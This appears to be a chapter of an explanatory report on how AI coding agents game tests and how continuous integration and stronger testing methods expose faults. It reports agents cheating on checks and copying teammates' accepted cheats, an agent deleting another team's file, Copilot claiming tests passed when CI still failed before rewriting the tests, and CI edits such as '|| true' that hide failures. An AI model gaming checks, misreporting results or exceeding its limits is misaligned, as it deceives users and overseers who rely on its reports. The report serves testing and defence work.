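An agent cheats if it satisfies a check by a route that it has reason to know the user would not accept. This is also called reward hacking. Current rates differ enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security startup launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios:

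| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

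The scenarios cover more than software tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) uses a definition of cheating that includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a limit. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A rate of 4.1% therefore does not mean that Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on 4.1% of coding tasks. The average also depends on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

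Cheating also depends on what agents are told and what they see other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. When several agents work on one project, a failed check may therefore not stop cheating from spreading, because other agents may copy the rejected attempt if they can read it.

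### Keeping test results informative

Held-out tests are the most direct response to overfitting. A developer can let the agent run the tax tests for 199 and 200 cents but hold back those for 201 and 202. The function that always rounds up passes the first pair and fails the second. A large gap between the pass rates on visible and held-out tests suggests that the agent has fitted its code to the visible ones.

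Held-out tests lose their value if the agent keeps seeing their results. Suppose each version of the function is wrong on two prices in five, and the developer checks it with five random prices. The chance that all five miss the fault is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the agent submits ten different wrong versions, each checked with five new prices, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

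If the developer uses the same five prices every time, the agent can also learn from the pattern of failures, even if the test code is secret. The agents in the Microsoft study saw only test names and results, and that was enough to guide them to 221 or 222 passes. After reporting a held-out failure to the agent, a developer should move that test to the visible suite and write a new held-out one.

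An agent cannot use held-back tests to find its mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to hold back tests that check the same requirements as the visible tests but use different inputs, because the agent still gets feedback on each requirement.

Held-out tests run on the same demos would not have exposed the unused libraries. Exposing them requires checking the deliverable itself. Someone other than the agent can write a small program that imports the library, then run the tests on that program. Ma and colleagues did this for the runs without access, but each of their programs took between 1,240 and 3,392 lines. Disabling a library function and rerunning the tests takes much less work. This works like a mutant that removes a whole function. If every test still passes, either nothing calls the function or no test checks what it does. A coverage report for the library's files alone would also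 show code that never runs. Neither method can find a missing feature, so someone also has to compare the library's contents with the request.

The agent should also not be able to change the tests used to judge its work. Otherwise, it could make a failing test pass by weakening an assertion instead of fixing the code. CI can replace the agent's copies of the tests with the approved ones before running them, as SWE-bench's grading program does. The workflow file and test settings need the same protection because they determine which tests run. When a task requires changes to existing tests, a person can approve those changes separately from the code.

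This protection solves only part of the problem. When Ahmed and Shinnar let Claude 3.7 Sonnet change either the code or the generated test, 18 of the 22 successful revisions changed only the code, but most of the 22 patches were still wrong.

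## What does continuous integration stop, and what appears after merging?

An agent can misreport its test results even if it has left the tests alone. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) describes a pull request in which a developer asked GitHub's Copilot to migrate a set of user-interface tests. Copilot's first version failed in CI. When the developer pointed this out, Copilot uploaded a new version and replied that it had resolved the issue and all tests were now passing, but CI failed again. The tests were still failing after two more attempts. Copilot then changed them to match the behaviour of the component they tested, and they passed. The developer merged the pull request, although two integration checks were still failing.

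CI gave the developer a result to compare with Copilot's message, but it could not show whether Copilot was right to change the tests. If the component was faulty, the new tests may be fault-enforcing, meaning they would fail as soon as someone repaired it. The developer was also free to ignore the last two failures.

### What CI adds to a local run

A CI server starts each job on a fresh machine, so code fails there if it depends on something left on the agent's own machine, such as a package the agent installed earlier or a database from the last test run. A project can also use CI to run the same tests on different operating systems or language versions, which an agent rarely does on its own.

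A workflow that runs the whole suite can also catch faults that the agent's own selection of tests missed, as the full suites did in the PatchDiff study.

CI also leaves a record that the agent did not write. For every check, GitHub stores the result, the start and end times, and the exact version of the code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports a case from a London startup where this record contradicted the company's own log. The company's agents merged pull requests with a script that was supposed to wait for the required check. On 1 October 2026, the script read a summary status instead, merged four pull requests and logged them as having passed CI. According to GitHub's record, the required check had failed on three and had not started on the fourth before the merge.

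The company had temporarily switched off GitHub's enforcement, so only the script could still block a merge. The script now looks up the required check for the exact version it is about to merge. A "CI passed" message from an agent or a script is only as reliable as the query that produced it.

### How often failed checks stop a pull request

Most of the evidence on agents' pull requests comes from the AIDev dataset, as did the earlier figures on how often agents submit tests. Nearly all of its pull requests date from 2025. Current agents are much stronger, so the numbers below describe how projects handled an earlier generation of agents.

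CI often finds something to object to. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, collected 99,930 workflow runs for these pull requests. About three quarters succeeded, and the others failed or ended early. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, counted how many of the 33,596 pull requests in the dataset developers merged. The two sets of figures do not line up by agent:

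| Agent | Workflow runs that succeeded | Pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64% | 83% |
| Copilot | 69% | 43% |
| Claude Code | 72% | 59% |
| Cursor | 79% | 65% |
| Devin | 81% | 54% |

(The success rates leave out pull requests that changed the CI settings.)

Codex had the lowest CI success rate and by far the highest merge rate. The agents work on different tasks in different projects, and these differences evidently affect merging more than the CI success rate does.

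Three groups of researchers read samples of rejected pull requests to find out why developers turned them down. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) looked only at bug fixes. Developers merged 65.0% of the 8,106 bug-fix pull requests and closed 26.1% without merging. In a sample of 326 closed ones, the most common main reason, at 22.1%, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Test failures were the main reason in 18.1% of cases and build failures in 2.1%.

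One of the rejected fixes was for Azure Cloud Shell, Microsoft's browser-based command line. The agent tried to resolve a version conflict between several modules. It uploaded one correction after another in response to the reviewers, but the pull request kept failing CI, and a maintainer closed it.

The 18.1% figure depends heavily on one agent. Of the 59 pull requests that failed because of tests, 50 came from Codex, and test failures account for 55% of its rejections in the sample. For the other four agents combined, test failures account for 9 of 235 rejections, or about 4%. More than half of Devin's rejected fixes were closed for inactivity.

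*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests of all kinds. Of these, 35.7% showed that the agent had failed, through a failed check or test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for organisational reasons, such as duplication or inactivity. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

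Ehsani and colleagues found visible faults in the code less often, in 133 of the 562 rejected pull requests they could still open. Of these, 99 had failed builds or tests. But Peralta and colleagues had excluded pull requests without human comments, and 228 of the 562 had no meaningful human involvement before they were closed. Leaving out the 228 raises the share with visible faults from 24% to 40%. Failures in tests, builds and deployment, together with incorrect or incomplete fixes, add up to 39% in the sample of bug fixes. The three studies therefore roughly agree, but they are not independent because they draw on the same dataset.

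These counts understate what CI contributes. If a build fails and the agent fixes the mistake before a developer merges the pull request, the pull request counts as a success and the failure does not appear in any list of rejections. A developer may also close a pull request that failed CI without saying why.

### Merging despite a failed check

A single failed check lowers the chance of a merge only slightly. Ehsani and colleagues estimate that each additional failed check is associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. For a pull request with the average 71% chance, one failed check would lower that to about 68%, and five to about 53%. The checks themselves may have a smaller effect than this, since a change that fails several of them probably has other problems that a reviewer would notice.

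Cynthia and colleagues measured how often developers merged agents' work without a clean result. They divided developers into core developers (roughly the most active fifth, by share of pull requests written or reviewed) and peripheral developers. They looked at 6,337 merged pull requests from before August 2025 in which the same person gave the agent its task and merged its work.

| Developer | All checks passed | Failing checks | No checks ran |
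|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 51.2% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| Peripheral | 43.1% | 20.0% | 19.1% |

The rows add up to only 79% and 82%, and the table has no category for the rest. The researchers also counted a result as failing unless every check ended in "success", so a harmless skipped job could put a pull request in the middle column. The share with a real failure may therefore be lower than the 16% to 20% in the table.

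Merging after a failed check isn't always careless, since the check may be optional or concern only formatting. In another pull request that Cynthia and colleagues describe, Copilot made an application remember the user's chosen view after a reload. The feature worked, but a formatting check failed. The developer corrected the formatting, tidied up Copilot's tests and merged the change once everything passed.

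A merge without any checks is harder to defend because in many cases no person has looked closely at the code either. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests and, in 79.1% of them, found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or added a correction. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' changes that pass a benchmark's tests, so a lack of objections is weak evidence that someone read the code carefully.

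### Flaky tests and unrelated failures

Developers also merge despite a failed check because they don't trust the result. A flaky test can fail on correct code because a network connection dropped or two operations finished in an unusual order. Even if each test in a suite of 200 fails at random only once in 1,000 runs, at least one of them will fail in about 18% of runs.

In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) examined almost 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects, dating from September 2023 to August 2024. Developers had rerun 52,610 of these builds, and in 67.73% of those, at least one job both failed and succeeded on the same code. Just over half of the projects had at least one of these flaky builds. The most common causes were flaky tests, network problems and trouble fetching the packages a program needs.

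Developers mostly rerun builds they already suspect, so the 67.73% does not mean that two thirds of all failures are false alarms. Known flaky builds make up only 0.7% of all builds. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, a study of failures unrelated to the change under test, cites older data from the CI service Travis in which 18% of test-suite runs failed and 13% of those failures were flaky. At that rate, an agent that blames a failure on flakiness without evidence will usually be wrong.

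Rerunning a failed build can help show whether the code is at fault, but a second failure doesn't prove that it is. In 29% of the flaky builds that Ge and Zhang identified, the first rerun gave the same result as the original run, and some builds needed 20 reruns before the result changed.

A passing CI run does not prove that the code is correct. At the startup that Manji describes, an engineer ran a test from an agent's pull request five times, and it failed three times. CI had reported a pass for the same test, which the engineer called "green by luck". If the test really fails 60% of the time, it has a 40% chance of passing a single CI run. If the agent can restart the job up to twice after a failure and only the last result counts, the chance of a pass rises to 78% (1 − 0.6³).

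Such passes are difficult to count because hardly anyone reruns a successful build. They matter most when the random failure comes from a real fault in the program, such as the double sale in the shop's reservation function.

Flakiness also depends on where a test runs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Project Flakiness*, studied 649 projects in OpenStack, a collection of open-source cloud software. They found 1,535 flaky tests that affected more than one project, and 55% of the projects were affected by at least one of them. They also found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some projects but stable in others. An agent that changes its own code in response to such a failure may be changing code that didn't cause it.

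*Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) separates flaky failures from unrelated ones. An unrelated failure is genuine and does not come and go at random, but the change under test did not cause it. For example, the result of the test that failed before the startup's four mislabelled merges depended on the date, and the test was also failing on the main branch that day. Running such a test on the code without the agent's change shows that the failure is unrelated, because the test fails there too, whereas rerunning it on the same day with the change does not help.

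Continuous integration can take hours to return a result. In Ge and Zhang's data, half of the builds that nobody reran finished within about two minutes. When developers did rerun a build, the median wait from the first start to the final result was two hours, and the average was 19 hours. GitHub also holds back builds from first-time contributors until a maintainer approves them. Ge and Zhang found 102,878 builds that had waited for approval, for a median of 1.5 hours and an average of 20 hours. By the time a delayed result arrives, the agent's session may be over, and whoever picks up the failure has to work out again what the change was meant to do.

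### When agents edit the CI settings

A workflow file is ordinary text in the repository, so an agent that can edit the code can usually edit the checks too. Suppose a project's workflow runs all its tests with the first of these lines. An agent could replace it with either of the others:

```yaml
- run: pytest
- run: pytest tests/unit
- run: pytest || true
```

The second line runs only the unit tests. The third runs all the tests, but `|| true` makes it report success even if some fail. Either change can make a failing build pass without correcting any code.

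Agents do not edit these settings often. In Ghaleb's data, about 7% of pull requests (2,383 of 33,580) changed a CI settings file, and such files made up about 1.1% of all changed files (7,817 of 711,923). Nearly all of them were for GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service. Developers merged 67.8% of the pull requests that touched CI settings and 71.8% of the others.

Ghaleb also found that workflows succeeded 75.6% of the time for pull requests that changed GitHub Actions settings and 74.9% of the time for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Copilot's rate was 6 percentage points higher when it changed the settings. Ghaleb interprets the overall result as a sign that agents handle CI settings as reliably as other code.

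That conclusion is too generous, because a workflow's success rate would also rise if it skipped half the tests. Most of the edits may well be harmless, such as updating a version number or adding a new job, but confirming that would require comparing which tests ran before and after each edit. For a single pull request, a reviewer can check whether fewer tests ran after the edit.

### Fixes that follow a merge

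The clearest sign that tests missed a problem in a merged change is that someone has to repair it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) tracked such repairs to merged pull requests from popular GitHub projects with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks). The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

The researchers first searched for candidate fixes. A candidate was a later pull request that developers merged in the same project within 30 days, that the dataset labelled as a fix, and that changed at least one of the same files. They ignored files that change all the time, such as lists of package versions. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each candidate with the earlier pull request and decided whether it repaired something the earlier one had introduced. A researcher rechecked a sample of these verdicts and found that 90% of the fixes the model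 had confirmed were real.

Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. Half of the fixes came in the first week.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged pull requests from the same period and found that 3.68% of the agents' needed a confirmed fix, against 2.34% of the humans'. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the data are compatible with anything from a slight difference to more than double the odds.

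The same agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes, and people opened 27.4%. A person may still have noticed the failure and asked the agent to fix it.

Pull requests that took many rounds of work before merging were more likely to need a fix afterwards. Among pull requests in the same project that touched the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. A long series of corrections before merging is therefore a good reason to test a change more thoroughly, even if the last build passed.

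The 4.5% is much lower than the roughly 20% of passing patches that SWE-ABS found to be wrong, but the two figures describe different work. Many real pull requests change only documentation or settings, and some had a reviewer who caught mistakes. The 4.5% also includes only faults that someone noticed and fixed. It excludes faults that surface after two months and repairs made in a different file or as part of a larger update, so it is best read as a lower limit on how often merged changes needed repair.

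### A study that found no greater risk

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) reached a different result two months earlier in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from the same Python projects and the same stages of each project's work with agents. At each of the four stages, a slightly smaller share of the agents' pull requests had introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last stage, and it was very small there too.

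The two studies identify faulty changes in different ways. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues worked backwards from repairs. They searched for commits whose descriptions contained words such as "fix", "bug" or "fail", then used the SZZ algorithm to find who had last written the lines that each commit changed.

Suppose a developer corrects the shop's tax function by replacing the line containing `//`, in a commit called "Fix rounding". SZZ finds the earlier commit that added that line and correctly marks it as the source of the bug. But a commit called "Fix typo in comment" also contains the word "fix", so SZZ would mark the commit that added the comment as the source of a bug. And if a repair only adds a missing check, there is no old line to trace.

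| | Follow-up fixes | Bug-inducing commits |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests compared | 2,012 by agents, 4,063 by people | 2,275 by agents, 2,275 by people |
| Projects | any language, at least 500 stars | Python, more than 100 stars |
| Latest pull requests | June 2025 | November 2025 |
| Sign of a fault | a later pull request repairs the change within 30 days | a commit described as a fix changes lines from the pull request |
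| Known accuracy | 90% of confirmed fixes were real | 39% of marked commits were real sources of bugs |
| Result | 1.62 times the odds for agents | no higher rate for agents |

The 39% comes from an earlier evaluation of the same SZZ program, which also found that it missed a third of the real sources. Errors of this kind tend to hide differences. Suppose agents really introduce bugs 1.6 times as often as people, and the false alarms are equally common in both groups. If 39% of the marked human commits are real sources and 61% are false alarms, the measured ratio would be:

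```
0.39 × 1.6 + 0.61 = 1.23
```

A difference of 60% would shrink to 23%, which is hard to detect in a sample of this size. The study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Their odds ratio rose from 1.41 with the unverified candidates to 1.62 after they removed the false matches.

Still, inaccurate matching cannot fully explain this, because it would bring the two rates closer together but would not put the agents' rate below the human one. The agents in the Python study often worked on documentation, package versions and tests, where mistakes are less likely to break the program. Some of that study's pull requests are also a few months newer. Neither study compared agents and people on the same kind of task, so a difference in either direction may partly reflect the tasks each was given.

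Takerngsaksiri and colleagues have the better evidence because they checked whether each later change repaired the earlier one. Based on their result, the agents of early 2025 probably had a somewhat higher repair rate, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The result is also weak evidence about agents from late 2026.

### Eight weeks of incidents in one system

Studies of pull requests show how often repairs happen, but not how a fault stayed hidden or who noticed it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records both in detail for a personal assistant that runs around the clock. The assistant collects information, runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner messages. It is not a coding agent, but Wu develops it with Claude, which works as one, so the record shows what can get past the tests in a system that an agent helps to build.

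The system has 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. A governance check is a rule about the system as a whole that a program verifies every day. For example, every job in the project's register must also appear in the server's schedule. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something had gone wrong while all the automatic indicators stayed green. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

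In one of them, a function looked for a settings file in three places, but on the live server the file was in a fourth, so the function ran without its filter for five days. The unit tests had passed because they were written with the same wrong assumption as the function and put their sample files where it looked.

In another incident, a new analysis job had passed its tests and was on the server, but nobody had added it to the schedule. It never ran, so it produced no error message or failing test.

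The most unusual failures involved the language models inside the assistant. A damaged character in some collected text caused an error, and the error messages ended up among the notes a model was supposed to summarize. The model used them to write a confident report about a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and the assistant sent the report to its owner. This failure was harder to notice than a crash would have been, because the false report was well written.

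About 70% of the incidents were found when a person noticed something odd in the assistant's output. Unit tests found almost none, because Wu included only silent incidents, and a fault that a test caught at once would not have become one. We therefore can't tell from the record how many other faults the 4,286 tests stopped.

Wu then reviewed the first 15 incidents to judge how well the governance checks had worked. The checks that existed beforehand would not have fully caught any of them, though they might have given a partial warning for two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of that kind of problem. Wu and Claude added new checks after each incident, and Wu judged that these would now block a repeat of 13 of the 15 (87%), either fully or at least by half.

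This is the operators' own assessment, made after the event, not a count of repetitions that the checks blocked. Wu did test the checks by recreating ten known incidents and six suspected weak points. The checks missed some at first and caught all 16 after further additions.

The need for such trials became clear when Wu found 67 governance checks that had passed for months without checking anything. Their code was stored under a name that the checking program did not read, so the program ran an empty instruction each time and reported success. Wu noticed the mistake only after breaking a rule on purpose and seeing that a new check did not report it.

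A check written after an incident also catches repeats only in the code it covers. Wu repaired a script that used a Python module without importing it. Two days later, an automated editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. A regression test for the first script would have kept passing. A scan of the whole repository for missing imports prevented a repetition, and it also covered scripts added later.

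## How can tests be made to expose more?

Wu found the 67 empty governance checks only by breaking a rule on purpose and seeing that nothing happened. Some methods for strengthening test suites similarly run the tests on code known to be wrong. Others generate inputs that nobody thought of, or take the expected result from a source other than the code. These methods help meet different conditions for detecting a fault, so a project can combine them.

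| Method | What it needs | Conditions it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|
| Running new tests on the old code | the code before and after the change | reveal |
| Mutation-guided testing | code that someone trusts | infect, propagate, reveal |
| Property-based testing | a rule that holds for every valid input | reach, infect |
| Differential testing | a second implementation | reveal |
| Separate authorship | a clear specification | reveal |
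| Realistic set-ups | knowledge of how the program's parts interact | reach |

### Running new tests on the old code

The method that takes the least extra work is to run each new test on the code both before and after the change, which adds one test run. The test should fail before the change and pass after it, as `assert tax_cents(199) == 40` does for the tax function. A test that only prints the result passes both times, which shows that it checks nothing.

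If a change adds a function, every test that imports it fails on the old code, even one without an assertion, so the failure alone doesn't show that the test checks what the function does. It is better to compare the new function with a stub that has the same name but does nothing useful. Regression tests should pass on both the old and new code, so a project can't require every new test to fail on the old code.

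Checking that a new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code does not catch a misreading of the task if the agent based both the new code and the test on it. Suppose the shop wants 10 euros off large orders, but the agent reads this as 10%. For an order of 200 euros, its code returns 180 and its test expects 180. The old code returned 200, so the check succeeds, although the correct total is 190.

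The old code is also only one wrong version, and often an easy one for tests to catch. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) also ran agents' tests on plausible but wrong patches, mostly failed attempts by weaker models. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote tests that passed on the human fix for 43.8% of C++ tasks, but tests that also failed on every wrong patch for only 25.0%. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, the shares were 22.7% and 4.5%. SWE-ABS also used plausible but wrong patches to strengthen a benchmark's tests.

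### Mutation-guided testing

Few projects have a collection of wrong patches, but a tool can generate mutants for any code. Mutation-guided testing means writing a test to detect each mutant that the suite misses.

Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that Meta used on its apps in late 2024:

1. The system receives a concern in plain text, such as a past fault that exposed private data.
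2. A language model rewrites a class so that it contains a similar fault.
3. The system discards the mutant if it doesn't compile or if an existing test fails on it.
4. The model judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original.
5. The model writes a test, which must pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

From 10,795 classes, the system produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. The model classified 4,660 of them as different from the original code, and the system generated 571 new tests. Of these, 277 executed no additional lines, so a tool that selected tests only by coverage would have discarded them. Engineers reviewed 191 tests for WhatsApp and Messenger and accepted 73%. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they considered only 36% relevant, but they often accepted others because those tests covered an awkward case.

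The main waste came from equivalent mutants, which no test can detect. A quarter of the 9,095 mutants were exact copies of the original code. In others, the model had only added a comment describing a bug that the code did not contain. Once the system removed the copies and the comments the model had added, it recognized 96% of the equivalent mutants in a sample. Engineers did not have to deal with equivalent mutants, because they reviewed only tests that had already detected a mutant. An agent that must reach a mutation score of 100%, however, may spend hours trying to write a test that detects an equivalent mutant.

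Google shows surviving mutants to developers during code review. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 24,000 developers have used the system. It changes only new or edited lines that a test already executes, with at most one mutant per line. Even so, developers at first called 85% of the mutants unproductive. One such mutant lowered the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test could detect this, but it would check an internal detail and fail whenever someone adjusted the number. Google used the developers' feedback to filter out such cases, which raised the productive share to 89%.

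*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs to find out whether mutants could have prevented them. For 70% of the bugs, the tests that existed before the fix missed a mutant in the affected lines, and the tests added with the fix detected it. A developer who had seen that mutant might have written a test that exposed the bug. The share of bugs that mutants could have prevented is probably at most 70%, because a test can detect the mutant and still miss the bug. Mutation testing also shows only whether the tests check an algorithm, not whether the developer chose the right one.

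A test in Meta's system must pass on the current code, so it can't expose a fault that is already there and may fail when someone fixes that fault. Mutation-guided testing is therefore most useful after someone has checked the code against the requirements.

### Property-based testing

A property-based test states a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a library generates the inputs. Suppose the shop stores the product names in an order as one line of text. With Hypothesis, a Python library, a test could look like this:

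```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def encode(names):
    return ",".join(names)

def decode(text):
    return text.split(",")

@given(st.lists(st.text()))
def test_decoding_restores_the_names(names):
    assert decode(encode(names)) == names
```

The rule is that decoding an encoded list returns the original list, so nobody has to work out the encoded text for any particular order. An ordinary test with `["pen", "ink"]` passes. Hypothesis tries 100 lists by default and, after a failure, searches for a simpler list that also fails. Here it would typically report the empty list, which comes back as a list with one empty name.

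The agent might fix this by making `decode` return an empty list for empty text. The test can then fail on `[""]`, because that list and the empty list have the same encoding. A name that contains a comma also fails, because it comes back as two names. These failures show that the format is at fault, so changing `decode` alone can't fix it.

The rule covers only part of the requirement. If the warehouse's software requires semicolons, the shop's two functions can both use commas and still pass every time.

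In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 look for such rules in 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, wrote Hypothesis tests, examined the failures and reported those it considered bugs. One function, from a toolkit for Amazon's cloud, was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks. The agent tested whether the chunks could be recombined into the original dictionary, and found that the function kept returning the first chunk.

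The agent wrote 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of the better-rated ones and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. At $5.56 per report, each valid bug cost about $10 to find.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used the same instructions with Claude Opus 5 on a harder set of ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. Maintainers have confirmed 65 new bugs. For one test of the job scheduler cronie, the agent also wrote a 92-line model of the rules in cronie's manual. For a job that should run every second day of the week starting on Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday as a run time.

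Neither experiment shows how many bugs the agents missed. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 365 faults planted in 40 Python libraries and chosen so that ordinary random inputs rarely trigger them. Nine models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the faults when told to test the documented behaviour with Hypothesis. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% with these instructions, but only 39.3% when asked just for a failing test, because it usually stopped after the first fault.

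In a sample of missed faults, 31% were missed because the agent had told Hypothesis to skip the inputs that would have triggered them, and another 31% because the range of generated values was too narrow. Like an ordinary test, a property-based test can miss a fault because its author ruled out the input that would reveal it.

### Differential testing

In differential testing, two implementations receive the same input and the test fails if their outputs differ. Carlini's agents used GCC this way when they wrote their compiler. The two implementations can also be parts of one program. A test by Naziri and colleagues compared two PostgreSQL functions, one that lists all the values in a group of rows and one that returns the value in a given position. With certain options, the list contained a first value but the other function returned nothing for the first position.

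*Ephyra* (2026) reports 167 confirmed bugs in six systems, including 63 in the database SQLite. Coding agents found them in sessions that combined differential testing, property-based testing and simplified models of the programs.

If two implementations give different outputs for the same input, at least one output may be wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness if both implementations could contain the same mistake. When a program is changed, its old version is a useful second implementation for checking behaviour that should stay the same, but a poor one for behaviour the change should alter.

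*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for regressions by generating tests that pass on the old code and fail on the proposed change. The more productive of its two methods first lists ways the change could go wrong, then plants those faults in the old code and writes tests to detect them. This method produced at least one such test for 7.9% of the changes it was run on. Each test failure could be a regression or an intended change, so the team asked the engineers which it was. In 8 of 41 cases it was a real bug, and 4 of these bugs would have led to serious failures in production.

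### Agents as auditors of test suites

Comparing several implementations can also expose weak test suites. Programming contest sites accept solutions that pass their hidden tests, so they can accept a wrong solution if the tests miss its error. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues gave an agent a problem statement and one correct solution, and asked it to write tests without seeing the solutions they would be used to check. The expected outputs came from several accepted solutions by human contestants, and a separate program rejected inputs that broke the rules in the problem statement.

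One experiment used 41 recent problems from the contest site Codeforces and 63 wrong solutions by language models that had passed the public sample tests. With up to 50 inputs per problem, the agent's tests detected 95.2% of the wrong solutions, compared with 80.9% for the best of five other methods. The 63 include only solutions that at least one method exposed, so both percentages overstate the share of all wrong solutions the tests would detect. The lead of 14.3 percentage points is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 33.1.

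On the site AtCoder, tests written by five agents exposed 906 wrong solutions among 20,375 that the official tests had accepted. But the agents' tests missed a slightly larger number of solutions that the official tests had rejected. A contest site would therefore gain more from adding the agents' tests to its own than from switching to them.

The audit also found that majority vote sometimes picks the wrong answer. For 15 of the 1,795 Codeforces inputs checked, several model-written solutions shared a wrong answer and outvoted the correct one. On AtCoder, the researchers withdrew 125 of one agent's 729 findings because a larger group of accepted solutions contradicted the eight reference solutions. Nearly all of these were for a single problem.

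### Separate authorship

A person or agent that has not seen the code can also write tests from the specification. The test author receives the request and the functions' names and arguments, but not their bodies. Someone then runs the tests on the finished code and compares each failure with the request. This adds a second reading of the task and the time needed to settle disagreements.

An experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues showed that hiding the code removes one source of shared errors. It is less clear how much a different author adds, since two authors can misread something in the same way.

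Jing and colleagues' results are indirect evidence that agents' errors are not independent. The best combination of model and instructions reliably found 86.8% of the planted faults, and all 16 original combinations together found 99.5%. But 30 of the 46 additional faults came from giving the same model different instructions. Combining several models' test suites added little in TestSuiteBench too. Model-written Codeforces solutions also shared wrong answers, which is another reason not to assume that agents err independently.

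None of these studies compares having separate authors write the code and the tests with having one author write both on changes to large projects. Until one does, the person who made the request is the safest independent source of expected results.

### Reaching code that needs a realistic set-up

Even a test written by an independent author has to get the program into the right state before it can check anything. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied this problem in the harnesses of ten AI agents. A harness is the program around the model that reads its replies and carries out its actions. On average, the existing tests executed only 44% of the harness lines that depend on a model's output. The tests never executed about 38% of the mutants (deliberately inserted faults) in this code, and they executed another 26% without detecting them.

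The tests need realistic model replies, tool calls and records of earlier steps, in the form that the harness expects. The researchers' test generator, HarnessTester, gives a model guidance on how these parts fit together and lets it look up their definitions. They tried it on 250 past bugs that the projects' tests had missed. The model, GPT-5-mini, received each bug's location but not its description or fix. A bug counted as detected if a generated test failed on the faulty code and passed on the fixed code, and a person confirmed that the test had exposed that bug.

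HarnessTester detected 43 of the 250 bugs (17.2%), compared with 2 for the strongest existing tools. Without the guidance and look-ups that made its set-ups realistic, it detected only 15. The tests cost $1.80 per detected bug. They missed the other 207 bugs even though the model was told where to look.

HarnessTester found 88 bugs in recent versions of the agents that were new to the developers, who have confirmed 69. In Browser Use, which lets a model operate a web browser, the harness is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets from its saved history. When a test placed a secret inside a nested list, the secret remained in the file.

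### Security scanners and performance limits

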